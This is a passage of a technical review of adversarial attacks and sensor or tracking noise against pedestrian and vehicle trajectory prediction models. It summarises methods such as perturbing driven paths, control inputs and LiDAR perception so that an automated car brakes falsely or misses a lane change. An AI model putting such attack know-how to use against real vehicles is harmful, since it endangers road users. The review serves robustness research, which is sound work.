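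An attacker can make a model forecast a collision between two people by moving a third person's past positions, as Saadatnejad and colleagues show in one scene. Which neighbours most influence a forecast seems to depend on the model. For the one pedestrian whose scene Zhang, Xu and colleagues examined in detail, the neighbours who most influenced MemoNet were walking towards that pedestrian, while those who most influenced Trajectron++ were walking away.

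### Where the perturbation goes

Saadatnejad and colleagues plotted the average size of S-ATTack's perturbation at each observed timestep. The perturbation tends to be larger at the last timesteps, which agrees with their test of random noise at single positions.

Nothing in the attack's rules favours recent positions. The cap is the same at every timestep, and the size penalty depends only on how much movement there is, not on when it occurs. The pattern comes from the optimisation. Suppose the forecast responds to small changes as a weighted sum, with weight $w_i$ on the position at timestep $i$. The smallest perturbation, measured by $\lVert R\rVert$, that moves the forecast by a distance $m$ is then

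$$r_i = \frac{m\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The attack moves each position in proportion to its weight in the forecast, because a centimetre of movement shifts the forecast most where the weight is largest. At the twelfth forecast timestep, the constant-velocity model gives the last observed position a weight of 13 and the one before it a weight of −12. Shifting that forecast by half a metre takes about 2 centimetres of movement at each of these two positions, in opposite directions, and none at the older ones.

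If a predictor fitted a straight line to nine observed positions, the smallest perturbation that moved its forecast half a metre would be large at both ends of the history. It would shift the newest position 13 centimetres one way and the oldest 11 centimetres the other way, with little movement in the middle. A perturbation that grows only towards the last timesteps therefore suggests that the networks estimate velocity from the most recent positions.

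The pattern also depends on how the attack uses the gradient. S-ATTack moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient, so from the first round the perturbation is larger where the model is more sensitive, even before the size penalty has any effect. Many versions of projected gradient descent use only the sign of the gradient and move every coordinate by the same amount. Such an attack would spread its perturbation almost evenly over the history even if one timestep mattered far more than the rest, so an even pattern would not show that a model uses all timesteps equally.

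The published curve shows the size of the perturbations but not their direction. The attack is mainly falsifying the pedestrian's velocity if the last two positions usually move in opposite directions, and mainly shifting the starting point of the forecast if they usually move together. The arithmetic favours the first explanation, but the curve can't confirm it.

### Unrealistic walks and near misses

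The main test doesn't require the perturbed history to be smooth or to look like a possible walk. Moving the last position forward by the maximum 0.2 metres and the one before it back by the same distance lengthens the last step by 0.4 metres. With observations 0.4 seconds apart, a pedestrian walking at 1.3 metres per second would appear to speed up suddenly to 2.3 metres per second. A faulty sensor or a false message could produce such a history more easily than a person on foot could. Most perturbations are smaller than this. The attack still works when the researchers smooth the history before it reaches the model, but less often.

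Collision rate also measures something different from forecast error. Two people walking side by side may be only 0.6 metres apart, so a shift of 0.4 metres in one forecast would count as a collision, although it would hardly change the ADE. A forecast that sends a lone pedestrian into the road instead of along the pavement would be much worse for a car relying on it, but would not count as a collision. The rise in collision rate from 7 to 88 percent therefore can't be converted into metres of error, but it shows that small changes in the history can override whatever the models have learned about keeping people apart.

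### Later attacks on pedestrian models

Newer models are also vulnerable. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) tested D-Pool alongside two newer models, AutoBot and EqMotion. EqMotion is designed so that rotating or shifting the history rotates or shifts the forecast in the same way. On clean histories, the two newer models were not clearly better at avoiding people: their forecasts collided with neighbours' recorded paths in 8.8 and 10.1 percent of cases, against 9.4 percent for D-Pool.

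In one scene, projected gradient descent moved EqMotion's forecast by more than 2 metres. The paper generally limits the perturbation of the whole history, measured by $\lVert R\rVert$, to 0.1 metres. If that limit applied here, EqMotion was at least as sensitive as a constant-velocity model, whose twelfth forecast position could move by at most 1.77 metres under the same limit. The scene was probably chosen as an illustration because the effect was large.

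*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used attacks only to evaluate a defence, running projected gradient descent on Trajectron++, AgentFormer, MemoNet and MID with ETH/UCY data. It counted a forecast as unsafe if even the best of 20 candidates had an ADE above 2 metres, a much larger failure than brushing against a neighbour. The limit on perturbation size applies to each person's whole history, so an attack may concentrate the entire perturbation on one or two positions. Such perturbations would be well suited to showing which timesteps matter, but the paper reports only how many forecasts remain safe.

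Neither of these later studies reports how its perturbations are spread over the history. The closest later check is by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who found the same tendency towards recent positions in the single pedestrian they studied. Researchers could measure this pattern in current models without a new attack, because every attack run already computes a perturbation for each timestep.

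## Attacks limited to motion a vehicle could drive

S-ATTack can move each of a pedestrian's observed positions separately. A faulty sensor might produce such changes, but a pedestrian could not. Most attacks on traffic models are limited to histories that a driver could produce, so an attacker could in principle mislead a nearby automated car just by driving. Because speed and steering link a car's positions to one another, this restriction affects both how much damage an attack can do and what it reveals about individual timesteps.

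### Limits on position, speed and acceleration

The attack by Zhang and colleagues perturbs one vehicle's history to maximise one of six measures: ADE, FDE, or the forecast's average deviation to the left, right, front or rear. It can move each observed position by up to 1 metre. Lanes in their data are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane can shift that far without leaving it.

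The perturbed path must also stay within limits on speed, on acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and on how quickly the acceleration changes. The researchers set each limit at three standard deviations from the dataset's average. The check also covers three recorded positions on either side of the perturbed part, so that the perturbed path joins the recorded one plausibly. If a perturbation breaks any limit, the software shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor until the path meets every limit.

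These limits sometimes allow violent driving. On Apolloscape, a set of urban recordings with six observed and six forecast positions half a second apart, they allow an acceleration of 9.9 metres per second squared along the direction of travel, which is more than a car reaches when braking hard on a dry road. On nuScenes, they allow 2.6 metres per second squared.

The white-box version of the attack starts from a random perturbation and takes up to 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The black-box version uses particle swarm optimisation with ten candidates. On Apolloscape the two raised the error by similar amounts, although the white-box perturbations were smaller. Zhang and colleagues think gradients add little because the limits leave only a small space to search.

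They tested three models, FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, on 100 scenes from each of three datasets. On average, the white-box attack raised ADE by 167 percent and FDE by 150 percent, and 62 percent of attacks moved the forecast by more than half a lane width. On Apolloscape alone, ADE rose by 239 percent when each position could move by up to 1 metre, and by 86 percent when the researchers reduced that limit to 0.2 metres. The increase in ADE shrank proportionally less than the permitted movement, perhaps because the limits on speed and acceleration more often constrained the larger perturbations.

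A real attacker would also have to predict how the surrounding traffic will move during the attack. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the other vehicles' recorded paths with forecasts in 75 scenes, the attack was 95 percent as effective. Removing half or all of the other vehicles from the scene made no clear difference. The forecast depended mainly on the attacked vehicle's own history.

The study didn't measure how the perturbations were distributed over the observed timesteps. It reports only that the perturbed paths often change speed or acceleration.

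### Why a less accurate model resisted better

Trajectron++ had the lowest error on clean histories but not under attack. On NGSIM, a set of motorway recordings, its ADE rose from 2.31 to 9.64 metres, while FQA's rose from 5.44 to 7.05.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the positions each model uses. FQA forecasts with a single LSTM and relies mainly on the last two observed positions, so changes earlier in the history have little effect. Trajectron++ also uses quantities such as velocity, which the software recalculates from the perturbed positions. A change to any position can therefore affect the forecast, which gives an attacker more ways to alter it.

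FQA's smaller increase isn't just a result of its large original error, because it also appears in the directional measures, where errors to the left and right on clean histories cancel in the average. An attack aimed at the left moved FQA's forecasts an average of 1 metre further left, and Trajectron++'s 4.6 metres. Perturbations designed for FQA, when transferred to Trajectron++, caused only about 17 percent as much error as they did in FQA, averaged over the six measures, so the two models don't seem to share the same weakness.

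But the researchers did not test the explanation by perturbing one position at a time, and relying on only two positions does not by itself protect a model. The constant-velocity model also uses only the last two, and on Apolloscape, moving them 1 metre in opposite directions would shift its six forecast positions by 8 metres on average. FQA must either respond less strongly to these positions or benefit from the limits on acceleration, which prevent the last two positions from moving apart so abruptly.

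The account of Trajectron++ also seems to conflict with Gibson and colleagues, who found almost all of its sensitivity in the newest position and velocity. The two findings may be compatible, because Gibson and colleagues perturbed each quantity separately, while Zhang and colleagues moved positions and recalculated the other quantities from them. The newest velocity then depends on at least two positions, and the newest acceleration on at least three, so changes to several recent positions can affect a model that is sensitive only to the newest state.

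A map made Trajectron++ harder to attack. On nuScenes, the version with a map had 22 percent lower ADE than the version without one on clean histories, and 31 percent lower under attack. Perturbing a car's history doesn't change the map, so its lane information stays correct.

### Misleading several forecasts in a row

An automated car makes a new forecast at every timestep, and a perturbation that distorts one forecast may affect the next differently or not at all. Suppose the newest position given to a constant-velocity model has an error $e$. On Apolloscape, this moves the last forecast position by $7e$. At the next timestep, the same error is in the second-newest position and moves the last forecast position by $-6e$. One timestep later, it has no effect.

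To keep the forecast wrong in one direction, each new position has to deviate further than the previous one, and the limit on deviation soon stops this. If $e_i$ is the error in the newest position at the $i$-th forecast, the six forecast positions shift on average by

$$e_i + 3.5\,(e_i - e_{i-1})$$

Over six forecasts in a row, the differences in brackets add up to $e_6 - e_0$. With a limit of 1 metre, this total can't exceed 2 metres, however the attacker spreads it across the forecasts. The largest possible shift is 13 metres summed over the six forecasts, an average of 2.2 metres each. An attack on a single forecast can shift it by 8 metres.

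The neural networks showed a similar drop. When Zhang and colleagues required one perturbation to distort all the forecasts made over 3 seconds on Apolloscape, the average forward or backward deviation fell from 6.31 to 1.55 metres, and the increase in ADE fell from 239 to 142 percent. Results for a single forecast therefore overstate what an attacker could do to a moving car, because the forecasts usually need to be wrong for longer than half a second before the car does something dangerous.

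Weaker attacks of this kind can still affect driving. In one Apolloscape scene, the attack could move a vehicle travelling alongside the automated car by up to 0.5 metres over 3 seconds. GRIP++'s average error to the left rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, so the vehicle seemed to be changing lanes. The researchers used the planning logic of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, to work out that the automated car would try to stop before the point where the paths crossed. This would require a deceleration of 12 metres per second squared.

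Most cars can't brake that hard, so a real car would brake at its limit, might overshoot the chosen point, and would risk being hit from behind. The average deviation in this case was well below the 1.85 metres that the researchers treat as likely to affect driving, so that threshold is only a rough guide. They also ran the Apollo 6.0 software in a driving simulator, where a crafted path caused it to forecast a false lane change and made the automated car brake.

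An attack can also hide a manoeuvre. In another scene, a vehicle was moving into the automated car's lane, and the attack delayed the first forecast of the lane change by 2.5 seconds. This delay could be more dangerous than needless braking because it leaves less time to react.

### Perturbing the controls instead of the positions

Setting limits on positions and then shrinking whatever breaks them is a crude way to keep a path drivable. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, and Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) perturb a vehicle's acceleration and the curvature of its path instead, and calculate the positions from these. Let $a$ be the acceleration, $\kappa$ the curvature, $v$ the current speed and $\Delta t$ the interval between observations. In the version by Schumann and colleagues, the speed and the heading $\theta$ change over one timestep by

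$$\Delta v = a\,\Delta t, \qquad \Delta\theta = \kappa\,v\,\Delta t$$

The vehicle then moves in the direction of its new heading, by its new speed times $\Delta t$.

The attack first runs the vehicle's equations of motion backwards to find the controls that produced the recorded path. It then changes those controls, runs the equations forwards to get a new path, and gives that path to the prediction model. It uses the gradient of the prediction error to adjust the controls again.

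This changes the meaning of a perturbation's timing. On a straight road, suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ to the acceleration for one interval only, and that the vehicle reaches its last observed position $n$ timesteps after the start of that interval. The vehicle keeps the extra speed, so its last observed position moves forward by $n\,\delta\,\Delta t^2$. A constant-velocity forecast $k$ timesteps ahead moves by

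$$(n+k)\,\delta\,\Delta t^2$$

Schumann and colleagues use 12 observed and 12 forecast positions, 0.1 seconds apart, and allow acceleration changes of up to 2 metres per second squared. Changing the earliest acceleration by this maximum moves the last position of the constant-velocity forecast by 46 centimetres, and changing the latest one moves it by 26 centimetres. Although the model uses only the last two observed positions, the earliest change has the larger effect because it shifts those positions further.

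The forecast from a straight-line fit to all 12 positions also moves by 46 centimetres when the earliest acceleration changes, because the change turns one steady track into another and both predictors extend steady tracks exactly. A strong response to early controls therefore doesn't show that a model uses old positions. The response to late controls is more informative, as changing the latest acceleration moves the fitted line's forecast by only 1.5 centimetres.

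A driver can hardly disturb one position alone. Moving a single position in the middle of the history by $e$ and leaving the others in place takes three successive changes in acceleration, of $e/\Delta t^2$, $-2e/\Delta t^2$ and $e/\Delta t^2$. If these changes are limited to 2 metres per second squared, the largest such displacement is 25 centimetres at half-second intervals and 1 centimetre at tenth-of-a-second intervals. If an attack keeps the start of the history fixed, displacements also tend to build up over time. A graph of displacement by timestep could then rise towards the present whichever positions the model used. To learn about the model from such an attack, researchers would also need to report the changes in the controls and the model's sensitivity to each position.

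Neither Cao and colleagues nor Schumann and colleagues report the average perturbation at each timestep.

### Holding the newest state fixed

Cao and colleagues ran a coarse test of the last timestep. They attacked AgentFormer and Trajectron++ on 150 nuScenes scenes in two ways, fixing the vehicle's state, including its position, heading and speed, at either the start or the end of the history. Because observations half a second apart are too sparse for good estimates of acceleration, they first reconstructed a denser, drivable path through the recorded positions.

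They also ran the position attack by Zhang and colleagues, but replaced its limits with ones based on real vehicles. The table gives the ADE in metres.

| Model | Clean history | Start fixed | Newest state fixed | Position attack, vehicle-based limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 3.39 | 2.23 | 1.88 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 3.81 | 2.54 | 2.20 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 1.93 |
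| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 3.58 | 2.49 | 2.17 |

When the attack had to keep the newest state fixed instead of the start, the rise in error was 55 to 79 percent smaller. Cao and colleagues conclude that the current state is important to the forecast. This agrees with the tests that disturb one timestep at a time, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the newest state, because fixing that state also restricts the position before it. A car that must arrive at the recorded position with the recorded speed and heading can't have been far from its recorded path just before. If its acceleration can differ by 2 metres per second squared, for example, the second-newest position, half a second earlier, can differ by only about 25 centimetres.

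The error still rose by 0.34 to 0.60 metres when the newest state was correct, so the models do respond to the older positions. Scenes where vehicles followed nearly straight paths were an exception, because there the attack with a fixed newest state caused more missed forecasts than the one with a fixed start. Cao and colleagues suggest that forecasts depend less on the current position in such traffic.

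The last column shows that a weak attack can make a model look robust. Under realistic limits, the position attack hardly raised the error, but the control-input attack found harmful histories that a vehicle could drive. The position attack probably discards most of these because it shrinks the whole perturbation whenever one part breaks a limit.

Cao and colleagues also connected the forecasts to two planners, a rule-based one that keeps to the middle of the lane and a flexible one that can choose more freely among paths. When the automated car followed a single 6-second plan, it collided in 26 of 150 scenes with the rule-based planner and in 10 with the flexible one. When it replanned every half second and the attack had to mislead six forecasts in a row, collisions occurred in 12 and 7 scenes, respectively. New forecasts evidently help the car recover, though not always. The other vehicles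 followed their recorded paths without reacting, which may have added collisions, and the results table has no figures for the planners without an attack.

### When the changed forecast may be right

A driver who is not trying to mislead anyone might also follow the perturbed path. A forecast that responds to the altered motion may therefore be sensible, even if it scores badly against the recorded future.

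The arithmetic supports this objection. In the example with an early acceleration, the forecast moves 46 centimetres forward because the perturbed car is now going faster and is already further ahead. The forecast is exactly right if the car keeps that speed, but it is 46 centimetres out when scored against the recorded future.

Schumann and colleagues tested how much the choice of attack matters in one setting. They attacked the forecasts of Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns from the L-GAP dataset, which 16 people had driven in a simulator. The attacks could move each observed position by at most 0.9 metres. The strictest version also had to find controls that would keep the car within 0.9 metres of its recorded path for the following 1.2 seconds, so that it could still complete the turn. The table gives results for attacks that maximise ADE, with accelerations averaged over the observed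 history.

| What the attack perturbs | ADE | Average acceleration | Largest displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0 m |
| Positions, with only the displacement limit | 4.045 m | 53 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| Positions, using the method of Zhang and colleagues | 3.073 m | 49 m/s² | 0.71 m |
| Past controls | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| Past and future controls | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |

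The two position attacks imply accelerations of five times the force of gravity, which no car can reach, so they provide little evidence about errors that driving could cause. The accelerations are this high partly because the positions are a tenth of a second apart, and the same irregularity in a track implies 25 times as much acceleration at that interval as at half a second. Zhang and colleagues' limits did not prevent these accelerations, perhaps because some of the simulated drives ended in crashes, which widened the range of acceleration that counted as normal.

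Requiring a feasible future removed 85 percent of the rise in error that remained under the attack on past controls. That figure may be too high, because the search for the largest ADE missed larger values. When the researchers maximised FDE under the same restrictions, ADE reached 0.581 metres, more than twice the 0.250 in the table. In that comparison, the requirement removed only about half the rise.

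Requiring drivable motion also seems to weaken attacks mainly by making the perturbations smaller. In all four control-input attacks described here, ADE rose by 0.9 to 1.1 metres for each metre of the largest displacement. If a car changes its speed once, at the start of the history, and then keeps the new speed, a constant-velocity forecast shifts by an average of 1.6 metres for each metre that the last observed position moves. Much of the added error from these attacks is therefore no more than a reasonable predictor would show when following a car that had changed its motion, and is not a sign of a fragile model.

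Schumann and colleagues believe that requiring a feasible future restricts the later observed positions most, because those positions must lead into it. They base this on example paths, not on averages for each timestep.

They also devised an attack that puts the car on a collision course while the forecast still looks the same. With control inputs, it succeeded in about 72 percent of cases and moved the observed positions by at most 5 to 7 centimetres on average. This is a problem for planners, but it is little evidence of sensitivity to the history, because most of the danger comes from the driver steering differently after the forecast, which no predictor can detect from the past positions.

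In a later study, the feasible attack did far more damage to one model. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Trajectron++ and ADAPT, using L-GAP as well as rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts. These are the ADEs in metres without any defence, with each perturbation limited to 0.25 metres.

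| Model and data | Clean history | Attacked history |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.663 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.867 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 4.989 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 0.655 |

On rounD, the error of Trajectron++ rose by nearly 20 times the permitted displacement, while ADAPT's rose by 12 centimetres. The first result is hard to explain as a sensible response to altered motion, because ADAPT avoided such a rise on the same roundabouts. On L-GAP, though, ADAPT's error rose more. A model's robustness on one dataset therefore doesn't carry over to another, and neither model is the safer choice overall. This study didn't measure how the perturbations were distributed over timesteps either.

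A forecast is most clearly wrong when the car has driven the perturbed path and then done something other than what was forecast. The false lane change in the study by Zhang and colleagues comes close to this, because the other vehicle stayed within half a metre of its recorded path for 3 seconds and never changed lanes. Even so, a careful human driver might have slowed down a little on seeing that vehicle drift closer. The failure is the size of the reaction, which ADE doesn't measure.

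### An attack that uses only yes-or-no answers

Most black-box attacks use the size of the forecast error to decide which perturbations to keep. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses only whether the error is above a chosen threshold. It starts with a large random perturbation that succeeds, then alternates steps that keep the perturbed history at roughly the same distance from the original with steps that bring it closer. It accepts only steps that keep the error above the threshold. The result is a small perturbation that pushes the error just above the threshold.

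The researchers tested the attack on GRIP++ and Trajectron++ with the nuScenes and Apolloscape datasets, allowing 1,000 attempts per scene. One aim was to change the manoeuvre that the model seemed to predict, by shifting the forecast an average of at least 2 metres sideways or 3 metres forwards or backwards. The attack achieved this in 41 to 81 percent of cases. Trajectron++ with a map had the lowest rate, 41 percent, compared with 78 percent without a map on the same dataset, which again suggests that a map helps protect against attacks.

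The other aim was to raise the forecast error. ADE increased by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2, but this factor mostly reflects how far the threshold was above the model's original error, because the attack's objective does not reward error beyond the threshold. For Trajectron++ without a map on Apolloscape, for example, the threshold was 3.5 metres and the error rose from 1.00 to 4.23 metres.

Li and colleagues report perturbations of 0.12 to 0.45 metres. They call this figure a mean squared error, which would normally be in square metres. If the figure is a mean squared error, the typical displacement is its square root, 0.35 to 0.67 metres, and the changes are less subtle than they suggest.

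The attack would also be harder to carry out in real traffic than its reliance on yes-or-no answers suggests. To get each answer, the software compares the model's forecast with the path the vehicle later took. An attacker on the road would see neither, and could at best watch whether the automated car braked or swerved. The search does not require a drivable path either. It keeps the perturbed history close to the original, on the assumption that this makes it plausible. When the attacks aimed to change the apparent manoeuvre, the researchers counted only those that, after the search, also satisfied a model of vehicle motion. They did not report how the perturbations were distributed over the observed timesteps.

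### Reaching the forecast through perception

An attacker can avoid precise driving by interfering with what the automated car perceives. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack targeting a parked vehicle. The automated car detects the vehicle with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and the attack causes errors in the detected position and heading. The predictor then forecasts that the parked vehicle will pull out. In 100 nuScenes scenes, this led to a collision rate of up to 63 percent and to sudden braking, acceleration and lane changes. The researchers also demonstrated the effect on a real test car.

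The objection about feasible futures doesn't apply here. The vehicle never moves, so any forecast of it driving away is wrong.

This study measured the effect of each timestep, which the studies of attacks that change driving did not do. Before designing the full attack, Lou and colleagues perturbed one of the five observed states at a time using projected gradient descent and added random noise to the others. The table gives the average distance in metres between the parked vehicle's forecast path and the automated car's planned path. A smaller distance means a greater risk that the car will react to a falsely predicted collision.

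| State attacked | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Oldest | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Second-oldest | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Middle | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Second-newest | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Newest | 2.7 | 3.9 |

For Trajectron++, perturbing the second-newest state did nearly as much damage as perturbing the newest, and perturbing the three older ones had little effect. Constant-velocity extrapolation produces the same pattern. Lou and colleagues attribute the Trajectron++ result to the weight its LSTM gives to recent inputs. AgentFormer depended more on the newest state alone, which they attribute to its coordinates being centred on that state. A parked vehicle may exaggerate the pattern in both models, because any change in its position looks like the start of movement.

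These results led Lou and colleagues to concentrate on the newest state when the automated car reaches a chosen point on the road. In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 50 nuScenes scenes and found that its effect didn't last long. The collision rate was 42 percent for the forecast at the chosen moment, but averaged only 26 percent over that forecast and the three before it. Their own attack, which aims to disturb the newest state at five successive moments, reached 64 percent at the chosen moment and averaged 53 percent over the same four forecasts.

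The need to follow a drivable path weakens driving attacks over time, but it constrains attacks that cause perception errors less. A driver who wants to mislead six forecasts in a row has to keep drifting in one direction and soon reaches the edge of the lane. Perception errors don't have to form a drivable path, so each new observation can be wrong in whatever way most misleads the forecast at that moment.

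## Noise and tracking errors across the whole history

A car on the road encounters ordinary errors at nearly every observed timestep, whereas an attacker chooses the errors that do the most harm. Researchers usually have to add ordinary errors to the recorded histories to measure their effect.

### Why recorded histories are cleaner than live ones

Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues explain in *Mind the Noise* (2026) that the makers of large traffic datasets merge observations from several vehicles or drones, then remove detection and tracking noise offline. Argoverse 2 tracks are therefore smooth even for objects up to 250 metres from the car, beyond the range of its own sensors. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) warns that models trained on such curated inputs often transfer poorly to live perception.

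Offline processing helps the newest positions most. Suppose someone walks at constant velocity and each of eight observed positions has an independent error with standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate. A live tracker that smooths these positions by fitting a straight line reduces the error to about $0.36s$ in the middle of the history, but only to $0.65s$ at the newest position, which has observations on only one side. Offline software can also include the 12 later positions in the fit, which reduces the error at that same position to $0.24s$ and the error in the estimated velocity to a quarter of the live tracker's.

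Smoothing might also leak future information into the history. If a pedestrian turns just after the forecast is made, a smoother that averages earlier and later positions will bend the path slightly before the turn. A network could learn to use that bend, which would be missing from a live tracker's output because the later positions are not yet available.

### How real errors are arranged in time

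*RealTraj* (2024) divides perception errors into missed detections, wrong detections and tracking errors. Their effect on a forecast also depends on how errors correlate across timesteps. Jitter is independent at each timestep, while drift persists, partly because trackers use filters that carry old estimates forward. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) notes that drifting positions can hide a person's direction of motion even when the tracker has linked every detection correctly.

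Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, model drift with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk that tends to return to zero. With $n_t$ for the error at timestep $t$ and $\xi_t$ for fresh Gaussian noise, each error follows from the last by

$$n_{t+1} = (1-\theta\,\Delta t)\,n_t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t$$

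They take the scale $\sigma$ from the measured errors of a real tracker and set $\theta$ to 0.15. If $\Delta t$ is one timestep, 85 percent of each timestep's error carries over to the next.

The table applies the earlier extrapolation calculation to these patterns for the twelfth forecast position in the ETH/UCY setting. In the last two rows, two people walk side by side a metre apart and the tracker swaps their identities.

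| Errors in the history | Constant velocity | Straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent jitter, standard deviation $s$ | 17.7s | 2.4s |
| Drift, standard deviation $s$, 85 percent carried over | 6.9s | 2.8s |
| The same offset $e$ at every timestep | e | e |
| Swap just before the newest position | 12 m | 0.4 m |
| Swap just before the four newest positions | 0 m | 2.5 m |

Drift reduces the straight-line fit's advantage over constant velocity from a factor of about seven to less than three, because averaging can't remove an error that successive positions share. Experiments with independent noise may therefore exaggerate the value of old positions.

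An identity swap severely affects a constant-velocity forecast, but only for one timestep. Once the two newest positions belong to the same person, the forecast is right for the person now being tracked. The straight-line fit's forecast barely changes at first, gets worse for four timesteps, and recovers only when the previous person's positions have left the history. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021) shows an example from drone footage in which the forecast for one pedestrian changed sharply after an identity switch.

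The position of a gap matters too. Software can fill a gap in the middle of the history by interpolating between the observations on either side, but it can only extrapolate across a gap at the newest end. If a pedestrian stops during that gap, the filled-in position shows them still walking.

A current traffic model becomes much less accurate when it loses object identities altogether. *HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested QCNet on Argoverse 2 with every object's current state but no links to its past detections. QCNet's minADE over six candidates rose from 0.65 to 2.00 metres, and its minFDE rose from 1.29 to 3.23 metres. Retraining its output stage with randomly masked histories reduced the minADE to 0.77 metres. About 90 percent of the rise in minADE therefore came from the unfamiliar kind of input, much as in the tests that shortened histories without retraining.

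The same study compared QCNet with HiMAP, the researchers' own model, which needs no identities and always reconstructs the past from unlabelled detections. Once tracking resumed, QCNet needed 13 tracked timesteps to outperform HiMAP on minADE and 14 on minFDE. Vehicles in the dataset travel 10.7 metres on average in those 1.3 to 1.4 seconds.

Knowing objects' identities may also help less than this suggests. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard, 2021) compared models trained with and without tracking information on Lyft recordings. With perfect tracking and one second of history, the ADE over 5 seconds was 1.33 to 1.35 metres, compared with 1.38 metres for the model without identities. Tracking errors that raised the ADE by only 3 to 5 centimetres would cancel that gain, and the researchers conclude that a noisy tracker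 can hinder prediction.

### Five traffic models with added noise

Salehi and colleagues added noise to Argoverse 2 histories and tested five transformer-based models trained on clean histories: DeMo, DeMo++, QCNet, SIMPL and Forecast-MAE. For each object at each timestep, they first decided whether the car's own sensors could detect it. An object always counted as undetected if another object blocked the line of sight. If the line of sight was clear, detection was certain up to 90 metres, and its probability then fell steadily to zero at 140 metres.

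Detected objects received sensing noise that grew with distance, and undetected ones received V2X noise with a standard deviation of up to 2 metres in the main tests. The study describes both as zero-mean Gaussian noise and includes no drift. The table gives the errors of DeMo++ in metres.

| Noise | minADE, best of 6 | minFDE, best of 6 | ADE, top-ranked | FDE, top-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
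| None | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.50 | 3.70 |
| Sensing only | 0.86 | 1.39 | 1.77 | 4.20 |
| Sensing and 0.2 m V2X | 1.03 | 1.57 | 2.06 | 4.67 |
| Sensing and 0.5 m V2X | 1.33 | 1.88 | 2.64 | 5.50 |
| Sensing and 1 m V2X | 1.82 | 2.52 | 3.54 | 6.90 |
| Sensing and 2 m V2X | 2.46 | 3.40 | 4.79 | 9.03 |

At the highest noise level in the table, all six candidates missed the true endpoint by more than 2 metres in 33 percent of cases, up from 12 percent.

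Sensing noise alone raised the minADE of DeMo++ by 41 percent, although Salehi and colleagues describe the models as largely robust to it. The noise has the same numerical value for position in metres, speed in metres per second and heading in radians. At 50 metres, these errors are 5 centimetres, 5 centimetres per second and almost 3 degrees. A heading error of that size can move a distant forecast position by metres, so position errors may not be the main reason for the increase.

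V2X noise, by contrast, changes only the position. With independent errors of 2 metres at intervals of a tenth of a second, a constant-velocity forecast that extends the newest displacement would have a final position with a standard deviation of about 170 metres in each coordinate. The final error of DeMo++ rose by only 2.3 metres for the best candidate and 5.3 metres for the top-ranked one. DeMo++ must therefore either average over many positions or rely on the speeds and headings in its input, which V2X noise doesn't change.

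minADE rose by 1.85 metres and minFDE by 2.28 metres. A displaced last position would produce similar rises in both, because it shifts every forecast position by the same amount, whereas a wrong velocity would make the final error roughly twice the average one. This explanation is inferred from two averages, and the study did not test it directly. Salehi and colleagues conclude that noise affects the shape of the path more than its endpoint, because minADE rose fourfold and minFDE threefold. But minADE started from a lower value, and the endpoint error rose more in metres.

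The top-ranked forecasts don't fit the explanation as well. Their ADE rose by 3.29 metres and their FDE by 5.33 metres, so much of the added error grew with time. A wrong speed, direction or choice of manoeuvre can cause this growth, but a displaced starting point can't. Noise also seems to disturb the ranking. In the scene the study illustrates, the highest-confidence candidate was no longer the most accurate under heavy noise.

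All five models lost accuracy, by a factor of about six in the worst case. Forecast-MAE had the largest errors, and SIMPL's minFDE reached about 5 metres, while QCNet and DeMo++ stayed below 4 metres. The two most sensitive models also rank lowest on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard. But in the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, the model that was least accurate on clean motorway data was the most robust, so accuracy on clean histories doesn't reliably predict robustness. Retraining DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE on noisy histories restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than a Kalman filter.

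### Which positions carried the noise

Salehi and colleagues also grouped targets by how much of their history the car had seen directly. For targets with over 90 percent seen directly, 2-metre V2X noise was still associated with a 52 percent higher minADE and a 37 percent higher minFDE. The researchers take this as evidence that a few bad observations can substantially worsen predictions.

Sensing noise could account for much of that rise. Across the whole dataset, sensing noise without V2X noise raised minADE by 41 percent and minFDE by 24 percent. Targets in the high-visibility group have sensing noise in nearly all their observations, and some of these targets may have no V2X observations. Noise in the neighbours' histories could also contribute to the rise.

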